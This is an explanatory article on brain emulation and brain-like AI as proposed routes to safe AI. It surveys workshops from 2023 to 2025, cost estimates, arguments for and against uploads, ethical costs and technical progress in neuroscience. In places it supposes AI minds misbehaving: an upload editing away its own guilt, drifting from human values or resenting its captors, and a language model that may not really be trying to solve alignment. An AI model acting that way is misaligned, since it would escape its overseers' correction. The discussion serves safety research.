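# Brain emulation and brain-like AI as proposed routes to safe AI since 2022

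## How brain emulation came back into AI safety

Brain emulation and brain-like AI are proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safe by modelling it on the human brain. The most literal version copies one person's brain into software. Less demanding versions would learn a rough model of a person from behaviour and brain recordings, or use brain data to help train ordinary AI systems. A separate line of work aims to build new machines that learn, and come to want things, in roughly the way people do. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) state the premise behind all these proposals, which is that humans are the only known general intelligence and manage to explore the world safely and to cooperate. They also concede that humans wage war and often fail to cooperate across social lines.

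The proposals respond to concerns about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, would want. Nobody yet has a dependable way to do this for a system much more capable than the people training it. Supporters of brain emulation hope that a copied human would already have human motives.

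A connectome is a map of which neurons in a brain connect to which. Simulating the brain also requires knowing how those neurons and connections behave. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. Most of the safety arguments concern uploads, which are whole brain emulations of particular people.

### Simulation and emulation

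*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating one, following the framework in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original brain when given the same inputs and starting conditions, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causal dynamics.

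Their example is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text, so it can convincingly imitate the writer's style and repeat the writer's opinions when questions stay close to what the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible one. A true emulation would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not supply the missing memories. A diary carries far less information than the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

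This matters for safety because a model that only matches outputs can be trusted, at best, in situations like those in its data. No one's personal records include the situations people worry about most, such as having great power over others or thinking a thousand times faster than everyone else.

The definition leaves the "chosen level of detail" open, and nobody knows whether a working copy needs only neurons and their connections or individual molecules as well. Zanichelli and colleagues classify a model as an emulation by how it was built, and treat its faithfulness as a separate quantity to be measured. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the original.

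Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a numerical measure of faithfulness, which Mineault and colleagues restate. If x(t) is the state of the brain and body at time t, then a model given the starting state x(T₀) should predict x(t) at every later time to within a fixed error ε. Taken literally, this is too strict. Nervous systems sit close to the edge of chaos, where small errors grow, so even an excellent model would eventually drift away from its original, much as a weather forecast does. Mineault and colleagues suggest testing long-run behaviour as one tests a climate model, by checking whether the copy's behaviour falls within the range of the original's. The looser test is probably the right one for an argument about safety, because it matters little whether an upload of a kind person makes exactly the choices that person would have made, as long as the person could have made them.

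### The debate before 2022

The modern discussion began with a workshop that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held on 26 and 27 May 2007. Its announcement, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), described emulation as a formidable engineering problem with a well-defined goal that might be reachable by extrapolating current technology. The organisers kept social consequences and philosophical questions off the agenda. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap came out of the workshop the following year and divided the work into scanning a brain at sufficient resolution, translating the scans into a working model, and building computers able to run it. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, lists the workshop participants who contributed material, including Randal Koene, Robin Hanson, Kenneth Hayworth and Todd Huffman. The field is small enough that all four are also on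 the attendance list sixteen years later. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

Around 2011, a common view among people who thought about AI risk was that emulation before AGI would be desirable but would not happen. Emulation needed decades of progress in microscopy and neuroscience, whereas AGI might come at almost any time. People also debated, without reaching agreement, whether brain science good enough to help build an emulation might also help someone build AGI without making that AGI any safer.

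The debate was still going on in March 2019, when Carboncopies ran an online workshop on brain emulation and AI safety. Keith Wiley, a member of its board, wrote in his summary, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019), that Koene opened by asking whether emulation would reduce the danger from AI, by letting people keep pace with it, or increase that danger. The danger might increase if one malicious person uploaded first and came to dominate everyone else, or if the research revealed the principles of intelligence to AI developers.

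The three guests gave him little encouragement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations on existential risk, doubted that uploading could keep humans competitive, just as not much could have been done to keep horses competitive with cars. He also worried about highly capable emulations that are not quite human, because giving up some of their humanity might give them an advantage. Ben Goertzel, who works on AGI directly, thought emulation was a terrible way to get to self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to do better. Sandberg and Koene were somewhat more hopeful about spillover. They reasoned that researchers can copy the brain's low-level machinery without understanding the algorithms that run on it, so their findings might not help AI developers much.

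### Why shorter forecasts reopened the question

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting described below, explains the renewed interest in emulation. After 2022, many people began to expect AGI sooner and grew more alarmed. Some of them then asked whether a concerted effort could speed emulation up enough to matter.

They were applying differential technology development, the idea of holding back dangerous technologies and accelerating protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Here the protective technology would be software minds that share human values because they came from humans, and the hope was to have some before anyone built an AGI that did not share those values.

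Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, attached three conditions to the strategy: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the speed-up must not bring new risks or ethical problems.

Simple arithmetic shows the tension between these conditions. Suppose that, without a crash programme, emulation would arrive in year E and AGI in year A. A crash programme brings emulation forward by e years and, because some of the neuroscience also advances AI, brings AGI forward by a years. Emulation then comes first only if E − e is less than A − a. Shorter AGI forecasts mean a smaller A, which makes the inequality harder to satisfy. It is a little strange that these forecasts revived interest in emulation, since on the face of it they are a reason to give up on it.

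There are two plausible explanations for the renewed interest. One is desperation, since expensive long shots become more reasonable bets if AGI is near and no alignment method looks dependable. The other is that the same progress in AI may have reduced E. Machine learning now does much of the tracing of neurons through brain images, which used to take enormous amounts of human labour. Foresight Institute (2025) gave both explanations when it announced a later workshop in the series, writing that advances in AI had made neurotechnology more urgent and opened new routes to it. Whether E has fallen as fast as A is an empirical question, and nobody at the early meetings had good numbers for either.

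### The rating of January 2023

According to Mineault and colleagues, participants at a workshop judged that, of all the ways neuroscience might make AI safer, emulation could do the most good but was the least technically feasible. The workshop took place in January 2023 and lasted two hours. Its organisers, Thiergart and Norman (2023), describe it in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*.

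After an opening talk by David Dalrymple, sixteen technical researchers and domain specialists brainstormed ways neurotechnology might help with alignment and sorted them into six clusters. One was whole brain emulation. Two others used brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, one to extract human knowledge and the other to give an AI a reward signal. The other three were enhancing people in general, studying how humans form values, and "cyborgism", which meant using technology such as AI to extend human abilities, for instance by interleaving human and machine thinking.

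The participants then ranked the clusters on four variables, and the definitions they worked from are worth having in full:

- Impact meant the good an approach would do for alignment if its success were guaranteed, ignoring how long it took.
- Feasibility meant the likelihood that the approach would work, given that sufficiently good neurotechnology and AI methods already existed.
- Timeline meant how long the necessary hardware, software and methods would take to develop if the neuroscience went very well.
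- Cost was a plain ordering from cheapest to most expensive.

Participants chose their own breakout rooms, and each room ranked every cluster on one variable. Nobody chose the cost room, so the organisers quickly did that ranking themselves. The approaches ranked highest for expected impact were also ranked the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was the exception, since participants thought it would be slow and hard to develop but didn't expect it to have much impact.

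The famous rating comes from perhaps five people per variable, and no one was asked to judge emulation as a whole. The definitions also shape the answer. "Most impactful" assumes that emulation succeeds and that the date does not matter, which are the two points in dispute. "Least feasible" is, if anything, harsher than it sounds, because the rankers were told to assume adequate instruments and, according to Mineault and colleagues, emulation still came last. Rankings also don't show the size of the gaps between items, so emulation may have come last by a small or a large margin.

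Thiergart and Norman call their write-up preliminary and ask readers to treat the cost results with caution. They advised exploring many neurotechnologies at small scale before putting serious money into any one. They reported agreement that emulation was among the most uncertain options, so concentrating on it could produce nothing while the alternatives fell far behind. They also suggested that an approach that adds more to AI capabilities than to alignment should possibly not count as an alignment approach.

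### Oxford, May 2023

The write-up appeared shortly before the larger meeting that Foresight Institute held outside Oxford on 22 and 23 May 2023. Allison Duettmann, who runs the institute, chaired the meeting with Sandberg. Thirty researchers from neuroscience, neurotechnology, AI and AI safety came to review the technology, outline paths to a full emulation and work out whether anyone could speed them up. Sandberg called his talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?", and the speakers after him covered most of that range.

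They disagreed widely about timing. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. Hanson, an economist who has written a book about a society of emulations, thought such a society could begin some time in the next century. Dalrymple presented a plan whose deadline was the arrival of AGI, which it assumed was ten years away. Lisa Thiergart, who had co-organised the January meeting, said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. She also warned that regulation and moral objections could slow emulation even if the technology worked.

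Several of the biologists thought their colleagues were leaving out too much of the brain. Renaud Jolivet complained that earlier talks had ignored glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and pointed out that nobody has good computational models of them. Barry Bentley presented data from the roundworm *C. elegans* showing that only about 1% of the neuron pairs whose activity rises and falls together have a synapse between them, which suggests that much of the signalling happens outside the connections a connectome records. Niccolò Zanichelli, later the lead author of the 2025 report on the state of the field, credited machine learning with transforming connectomics but doubted that either static maps or recordings through brain-computer interfaces would yield a detailed reconstruction of a human brain.

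Jacob Cannell raised a problem that would remain even if all the biology went well. He argued that nobody will have an economic reason to use an emulation unless scanning, imaging and running it costs no more than building and running an AGI.

In an informal survey, the participants estimated how likely AGI was within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years. Their answers varied, but they tended to regard short timelines as plausible. They also listed obstacles to emulation, including most neuroscientists' scepticism and the damage that the billion-dollar Human Brain Project had done to the field's credibility.

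Working groups then drew up eight projects, and everyone voted. First place and $3,000 went to a survey comparing methods for imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins in preserved tissue. The money was for organising a follow-up workshop where the group would write the survey. Second place and $2,000 went to a plan to find the simplest possible set of neurons, upload it and check that the copy had captured a memory. That group expected the project to cost between $550,000 and just under $1 million, so the grant paid for one contributor to write a full experimental specification and look for funding. Third place and $1,000 went to a chart of brain-computer interface approaches that might help with alignment. A $10 million proposal to learn a "lo-fi" copy of a mouse from recordings of its life came sixth.

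The prizes totalled $6,000 and paid only for preparatory work, in the form of a survey, a specification and a chart. This is a tiny sum for a technology whose backers talk in billions. The focus on preparation does fit the meeting, where people who disagreed about almost everything else agreed that they needed better information. They also broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed replacing, and the organisers hoped to publish a new one at the next year's workshop.

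### Berkeley, May 2024

That workshop took place in Berkeley, California, on 21 and 22 May 2024, with about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders. The scope had widened to a comparison of four routes to aligned AGI, one of which was full emulation. The new roadmap was still at the planning stage, and a working group estimated that it needed a few more months.

The other three routes were lo-fi emulation, brain-computer interfaces and "prosocial" AI, which would build human social traits such as empathy into artificial agents. This broadening follows naturally from the January 2023 rating, because when the most valuable option is also the least feasible, people look for related options that are more feasible. Mineault and colleagues describe the search for alternatives in the same way. Participants voted on the approaches, split into groups and produced rough figures, which Rao (2024)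 collected in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*.

| Route | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Full ("hi-fi") human emulation | $2–4 billion | about 10 years |
| Lo-fi emulation of a mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Lo-fi emulation of a human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Brain-computer interfaces | over $1 billion | more than 5 years |
| Prosocial AI | $1 million to begin | 3 years |

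Rao calls these ballpark estimates and notes that not everyone agreed with them. Some also conflict with each other. The group working on lo-fi emulation allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive model of a human, nearly three times the figure in the comparison. Most of the people estimating hoped to do the work themselves, so their cost estimates are probably more likely to be too low than too high.

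The workshop did not settle on one approach. According to its comparison of risks and benefits, full emulation would solve alignment outright, because a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human would be aligned with humans. The listed drawbacks are technical difficulty, a development time of 5 to 20 years that might be too long if AGI arrives soon, and the chance that even a partly finished emulation would influence AGI development. Lo-fi emulation scores better on timing but worse on reliability, because the data are scarce and a model learned from them may fail in situations they do not cover. The hi-fi group considered its own approach the safer of the two but saw value in combining them. The comparison also includes brain-like AGI, which would be built on the brain's principles without copying any particular person. It might be easier to interpret and control, but the research might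 also help others build unaligned AGI sooner.

Jan Kirchner of OpenAI said that uploading or direct links to AI might help people keep up with increasingly complex systems, but that humans could be at risk even with such links.

### The money that followed

Foresight had begun its AI Safety Grants in 2023, and neurotechnology is one of the areas they cover. Three recipients presented at Berkeley. Catalin Mitelut was building machine-learning models of rodent behaviour, Logan Collins was developing a faster X-ray method for mapping brain tissue, and Roman Bauer was simulating how a brain grows from a single precursor cell. Rao also describes two larger plans. One was a $20 million programme of fast grants with a grand prize for achieving whole brain emulation. The other was a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain, an idea that had come sixth in the vote a year earlier. Both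 had only been announced; the institute was still inviting advisers and donors to join the programme, and it said it would publish the prize rules in the coming months.

Another funder, the Fieldcrest Foundation, paid for the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which appeared that September and covers much of the technical ground of the 2008 roadmap. Three of its five authors had taken part in the Berkeley working groups. The report leaves aside ethical and social questions, and treats easier alignment as one of several motives for emulation, alongside basic science and testing medical treatments.

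By 2026, the revival was visible outside the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists emulation as an alternative path to AGI with its own bottlenecks, and cites the 2023 Oxford workshop as a sign of renewed interest. However, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, presents a case against early emulations based on the field's record of failed projects and on limits in scanning and computing. On that view, emulations will probably come in the distant future or after AGI, if at all, which is roughly where the argument stood in 2011.

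## Why an uploaded person might be safer than a designed AI

Uploading is attractive because it would spare AI developers the job of giving a new mind its motives. If a person cares about other people, and software reproduces the way that person's brain works, then the software should care about other people too, even if nobody can explain what caring consists of. The argument has four premises:

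1. Humans have human values, and some humans have values good enough that others could trust them with a lot of power.
2. A faithful copy of a brain keeps the values of the person it came from.
3. Software can run faster than a brain, and in many copies, so a few trusted people could get through an enormous amount of work.
4. The copy's values survive the speed, the copying and the power.

If all four premises hold, uploads would be more capable than ordinary people and about as trustworthy. Supporters often don't state the fourth. *Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the conclusion carefully, saying that we could trust the judgement of digital people as much as we trust any human's. How reassuring that is depends on how much power the human has.

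### Bostrom's three reasons

The best-known version of the case comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mineault and colleagues summarise it as three reasons to think emulation is a safer path to AGI than the alternatives. First, people have a lifetime's practice at predicting other people, so they and a mind copied from a human should be able to understand each other. Second, emulations should inherit human motives and values. Third, takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, should be slower. Emulation is a brute-force method that needs huge investments in scanning and recording equipment, so people should see it coming and have time to prepare, whereas a designed AI might leap ahead after a single insight.

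Mineault and colleagues easily find flaws in all three. People may be unable to follow the reasoning of a simulation that runs much faster than they do. Human motives include aggression and a desire for power. Takeoff could still be quick if crude early simulations help to build better ones. They reply on Bostrom's behalf that emulations only have to be safer than the other ways of reaching AGI. That standard is much easier to meet, but it means the case for uploading weakens as ordinary alignment research makes designed AI safer.

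*Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a 2011 post on the Extropy mailing list, also supports the case for a slow takeoff. Running an emulation faster or copying it adds brainpower immediately, but making it more intelligent is slow, so no single agent would be likely to get far ahead of the rest. The post adds a caveat about massive numbers of copies of one individual, which is a problem for supporters because copying a few trusted people in bulk is one of the main things they want to do.

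### Running trusted researchers faster

The most concrete proposal is Dalrymple's "uploading moonshot", which he presented at the 2023 Oxford workshop. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Later that year he discussed it with Sandberg and Thiergart in the LessWrong discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* ("davidad" is Dalrymple's online name). The host, who posts as jacobjacob, described uploading as a third option besides slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive, because uploaded researchers could be run faster.

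The project would begin by finding trusted people who are good at alignment research and willing to be uploaded. Technicians would scan their preserved brains, and engineers would use recordings from living tissue to turn the scans into working models. The uploaded researchers would work on alignment at high speed or in many copies, finishing in a few calendar years what would otherwise take much longer. AI developers would use the results to build AGI.

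Running more uploads increases the total research done, but it doesn't give any one of them longer to think. If N uploads run at s times human speed for t calendar years, they do N × s × t researcher-years of work, but each thinks for at most s × t years. A sceptical memo by djbinder (2026), *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts the limit for early emulations at about five times human speed. Twenty uploads working at that rate for two years would do 200 researcher-years of work, with ten years of thinking each. That ten-year limit is serious if each idea in alignment has to wait for the one before.

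jacobjacob compared the moonshot with Superalignment, OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an automated alignment researcher. Both plans give the work to software because biological humans may be too slow, and both then have to trust the software. In the language-model version, someone must first establish that the model is really trying to solve alignment, which is a good part of the problem they wanted it to solve. In the upload version, someone must establish that the copy is faithful. Nobody can do that yet either, but it is a problem in neuroscience, where experimenters can check their answers against living brains, and the original was a person whom colleagues knew. The great disadvantage is that language models exist and uploads do not.

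An honest upload might still get alignment wrong, and running people faster doesn't correct a blind spot they all share. Readers of the dialogue disagreed about what a community of unenhanced researchers would achieve in a hundred years. One thought they could solve alignment if it is solvable. Another expected them to settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and then kill everyone by using it.

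It is also unclear whether the first uploads could do research. Dalrymple had warned that they might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories, because the simulation would leave out plasticity, the changes in connections that underlie learning. Some readers thought this was a fatal problem. One conceded that a frozen emulation of the physicist Edward Witten would know a great deal of string theory, but doubted that it could write a groundbreaking paper, since that requires building new knowledge on new knowledge for weeks or months. Someone else suggested copying a mathematics olympiad gold medallist at the door of the exam room, who might well do fine, though most of the medallist's learning would have happened in the months before the scan.

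Dalrymple answered that short stretches of thought might be enough if "factored cognition" works, meaning that people can break a hard problem into small pieces and solve each one separately. He was very unsure about this. He also thought that even uploads with working plasticity would not save the world, and said this was partly why he had stopped pursuing the idea.

*Digital people could make AI safer* describes more ordinary ways uploads could help. Developers could consult a digital person for human judgement more cheaply than a biological one, though djbinder's cost estimates suggest early emulations would be more expensive. Digital people would also do much of the work that makes AGI commercially attractive, so companies would have less reason to build it. Dealing with digital criminals would teach society to secure and police large computers before it had to deal with hostile AI. The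 post also gives reasons for doubt. An economy full of digital workers would grow faster and might spend more on AI in total, and the social upheaval could leave governments less able to cope.

### Turning one person into a superintelligence

Even fast uploads are only human, and an AGI might become far more intelligent than any of them. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon described emulation as a step that may help in building safe AI but is not a stable end state. A more ambitious idea is to make the upload itself the safe AI. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which opposes the research because partial results would help AI developers, grants that a true upload could raise its own intelligence and then somehow prevent a catastrophe.

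Engineers would start with an upload whose character they had checked. They would make a small change, such as a larger working memory, and compare the altered copy with the original. If the copy's values seemed intact, they would keep the change and try another. Otherwise, they would go back to the saved version. Enough rounds of this would turn the uploaded person into a superintelligence.

Small risks accumulate over many changes. If each change has a 99% chance of preserving the person's values, and failures are independent and unnoticed, the chance that the values are still intact after 100 changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Checking against earlier versions should improve these odds considerably, at least in the early rounds. Later checks may be less reliable, because the original would be judging a mind that understands far more than it does, including about the original itself.

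djbinder doubts that a person is even the right starting point. Minor biochemical changes already alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent is a far bigger intervention than any drug. Engineers would probably find its effects harder to interpret than changes to an artificial system whose architecture they control. This is a fair point about engineering, but the attraction of the idea was never that brains are easy to modify. It was that a person starts out with decent motives, and an artificial system may not.

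### Whether human values are good enough

Bostrom compares Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem about as different as two personalities can be, but their brains had nearly the same architecture, and among all possible minds the two would count as virtual clones. If that is right, almost any human is a better bet than a mind very unlike ours. But every tyrant in history was also human, so an uploaded person could be comprehensible and still be dangerous.

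Supporters can answer that nobody proposes to upload a random person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to upload first, assumes that the copy inherits the person's traits, so the choice of person is very important. Mineault and colleagues are wary of relying on that choice. They suggest that even Gandhi would be a philosophically troublesome template, and that exceptional intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. They would rather copy selected human abilities, such as cooperation and robust perception, than a whole person.

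People regularly choose others for positions of trust, with tolerable results. But much of the good behaviour of judges and presidents may depend on their having colleagues, rivals and successors. A record of decency among equals is weak evidence of how someone would behave if they had no equals.

### How small errors change a person

The copy might also not be the same sort of person as the original. djbinder distinguishes the brain's moment-to-moment signalling from the rules by which its connections change. The signalling seems robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, but the rules seem delicate. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore be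 coherent but drift away from the original, much as a person might after years on a drug. In a worse case, it would be in effect drunk or insane.

This evidence counts more strongly against an exact copy than against a safe one. Millions of people take antidepressants and keep their consciences, and the copying argument only requires that the conscience be preserved. But drugs in common use have passed trials that screen out those that do serious harm, while errors in a simulation have not been screened this way. djbinder adds that wrong rules could push an emulation into states that no biological brain can enter, where experience with drugs would be no guide. In the comments on *Digital people could make AI safer*, its author accepts that digital people might be less predictable, but still thinks that is a good trade for approximately human values, which AI systems lack by default.

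One participant in the LessWrong dialogue gave a more ambitious reply, arguing that if a scan captures the physical causes of all the brain's processing, people could deduce how the copy will behave in new situations instead of extrapolating from its past behavior. Another participant worried about "humanish" systems, which look and behave like humans but work differently inside, but expected that researchers could expose them through experiments that check whether a given response has the same causes in the emulation as in the biological brain.

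This all assumes that the builders make an accurate copy by measuring the brain. In practice they would be tempted to adjust a poor model until it behaved well, and the dialogue warns of endless parameter-fiddling in which a good fit hides a bad model. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an extreme case in which a company builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is incoherent at first and becomes a functioning mind only after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error. The company then edits her until she stops having unwanted thoughts. Her good behaviour now comes from training, as a language model's does, so nobody can claim that she simply inherited it from the volunteers.

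### Speed, isolation and power

Even a perfect copy would wake up in circumstances that no human has ever experienced. If it ran faster than a human, every delay in the outside world would feel proportionally longer. At five times human speed, its colleagues' weekend would last ten days. At a hundred times, should that ever become possible, a one-hour meeting would take more than four days, and ordinary friendship with biological people would end. djbinder does not think it is obvious that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy under these conditions. Nobody has relevant data, and the nearest human examples, such as absolute rulers and prisoners in solitary confinement, are not encouraging.

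Access to its own code would add to the risk. An upload might begin by removing fatigue, which seems harmless, and then remove grief and guilt because they get in the way of important work. Each edit might seem reasonable to the upload, but earlier edits would already have changed how it judges them.

Sensible precautions include raising the upload's speed gradually, uploading several people of different temperaments who watch one another, and letting nobody edit themselves alone. These are roughly the precautions one would take with a designed AI, so the more of them an upload needs, the less of its safety comes from being human.

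### Volunteers and owners

The scanning methods under discussion destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would have to die, at least temporarily, for an uncertain chance of waking up as software. Critics of the moonshot suspect that anyone who agrees to this is highly unusual and possibly a fanatic. Its defenders point to astronauts and mountaineers, who accept serious risks for things they care about, and to people who are about to die anyway. The critics reply that astronauts expect to come home. They add that the plan needs volunteers who are also good at alignment research, which must be a very small group.

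The first upload could not prove to later volunteers that people survive uploading just by reporting that it had survived. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on long-term preservation of the dying, one respondent pointed out that a faithful copy of an enthusiast for uploading would be enthusiastic by definition. *Replication Ethics* (2017) makes the more basic point that an emulation of someone's brain, even if it is conscious, need not be that person. Whether it is the same person hardly matters for the safety argument, because the copy's values would be useful either way. But volunteers would care a good deal, and this would affect what kind of people volunteer.

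The volunteer's character protects nobody if someone else controls the file. A thief or a government could run a stolen copy in private, lie to it about its situation, and restart it whenever it refused to cooperate. One commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* feared that sadists would create large numbers of minds in extreme suffering, and considered this reason enough to slow the research down. The post's author replied that the question was whether digital minds should arrive before or after AGI, and that such threats would lead people to police computing more thoroughly. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open research makes emulation safer if operators can keep their machines secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness. With a small group of trusted uploads, the owners have to keep every copy secure, because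 a thief needs only one.

### Uploads compared with language models

djbinder believes that people have better grounds for trusting a language model than an upload. Researchers can see much more of what happens inside one, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing it. An upload would be software too, and engineers could read off the state of every simulated neuron, but they would have little idea what most of it meant. Mineault and colleagues hope that interpretability methods, which try to work out what the parts of an artificial network are doing, might eventually help people understand and steer whole-brain models. They call this speculative.

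Defenders rely on people's familiarity with human minds. A participant in the LessWrong dialogue said that people know roughly how human minds work, or at least the signs that something is seriously wrong, and that human minds usually fail in human ways. Old friends could talk to an upload and notice if it had become cold or grandiose, whereas nobody has that lifelong familiarity with a language model. Friends do miss things, though, and they would miss more as the upload grew faster and stranger.

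djbinder also argues that language models already encode a rich model of human values from the writing they learned from, so nobody needs an upload to find out what those values are. This is a good argument against creating an upload as a specimen to study. It has less force against creating one as a trusted agent, because knowing what people value is different from wanting it, as any competent swindler demonstrates.

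So the comparison depends largely on how accurate the copy is. If a well-chosen person were copied nearly perfectly and run at roughly human speed, decades of evidence about that person's character would apply to the copy, and there is no similar evidence for any language model. A rough copy would be riskier than a well-studied language model, partly because it would seem human enough for people to trust it without good reason.

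### The moral cost

An upload is a strong candidate for moral status, meaning that what happens to it would matter for its own sake, and most of what developers would do to check that it is safe would be wrong if done to a person. Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to list ten such wrongs: her creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Deception is especially hard to avoid, because a test of how she behaves when free works only if she believes she is free, and for the same reason she cannot give informed consent to it. Her makers might offer her pleasant experiences in return, but these would not compensate another copy that they had deleted. They might also argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise create an upload first, but if every company acts on this argument, together they create the race.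 Emulations might not be conscious, but Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the probability that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1%. They argue that even 1% would be enough to demand a justification, given the number of copies and the length of the testing. They do not claim that such a mind is impossible to align ethically, but they would delay creating one until someone has worked out how to do it. Mistreatment also creates a practical problem, because an upload with normal human values would have normal human reasons to resent its captors.

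## What a full emulation requires and how far each step has come

Nobody has built a faithful emulation of any animal, not even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Progress towards copying a brain accurately enough for uploading is very uneven. Researchers can now map the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, but they have hardly begun to measure how wiring changes as an animal learns.

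Emulating a brain takes six steps. Researchers record activity in living brains, preserve and scan a brain, trace its wiring, fit a functional model (rules for how neurons respond to input and change over time), connect the model to a body, and check the result against a real animal. To upload a person, they would have to scan that person's own brain, because nobody else has the same wiring, but most of the recordings would have to come from animals, other people and cells in dishes.

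### The minimum standard

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that meets the minimum requirements to count as an emulation. They draw these requirements from seven dimensions, each ranging from pure simulation to close biological detail. One is neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that alters how neurons respond.

| Dimension | Pure simulation | Intermediate levels | Closest to biology |
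|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Statistical rules, some based on partial maps | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | One or more brain areas, then roughly the whole brain | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory, then finer subclasses | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Short-term changes, then more lasting ones that depend on the timing of spikes | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
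| Neuron model | None | Units with a firing rate, then single points that fire spikes | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | One chemical, such as dopamine, then several | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Slower than spikes, then as fast as spikes | Microseconds or faster |

A model could meet the minimum and still be a bad copy. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on a similar set of scales, none did well on all. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a simpler list of requirements for any viable emulation: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has all four.

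### Recording activity

The first step is to record when each neuron in a living animal is active, ideally along with what the animal is seeing and doing. Modellers use some of these recordings to adjust a model until its neurons behave like the recorded ones, and then test it on recordings they held back.

Implanted electrodes can record individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons send, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Calcium imaging covers far more. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium rushes into a firing cell, and film the brain through a microscope. In mice, they have filmed up to a million neurons at once, around 1% of the brain, but at only two frames a second, which is too slow to separate spikes. Newer proteins respond directly to voltage, and fast enough to track spikes. One team used them to film about 25,000 to 33,000 neurons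 in zebrafish larvae at more than 200 frames a second, though it presented data from only one fish.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time. The closest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*, a worm with far fewer neurons than the fish. Critics often treat the lack of a worm emulation as proof that the field is making no progress. Schons replies that the worm is hard to film. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that no tracking software can follow, so recordings of moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. This is a fair explanation for the incomplete recordings, but it does not help much with the worm's chemistry, which includes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling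 molecules that current models leave out.

Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will stay out of reach. Optical methods need genetic engineering and a clear view of the tissue, and light scatters too much to reach deep neurons in any large brain. Surgeons have recorded about 100 human neurons at once from a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Anyone who wants to emulate a person would therefore have to infer what most of the neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

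### Preserving and scanning a brain

Scanning starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals to preserve its structure, cut it into thin pieces and photograph them in enough detail to show synapses, which produces a vast stack of images. The process destroys the brain, so a team cannot scan the same person again if it later finds that it needed a molecular label it did not use. In mouse research, it can repeat the work on another animal.

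Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopy. Technicians cut brain tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image them with electron beams, which capture the outlines of cells in fine detail. But the greyscale images show little about which receptors and signalling chemicals a synapse uses. These molecules help determine how strong the synapse is and how the neuron responds.

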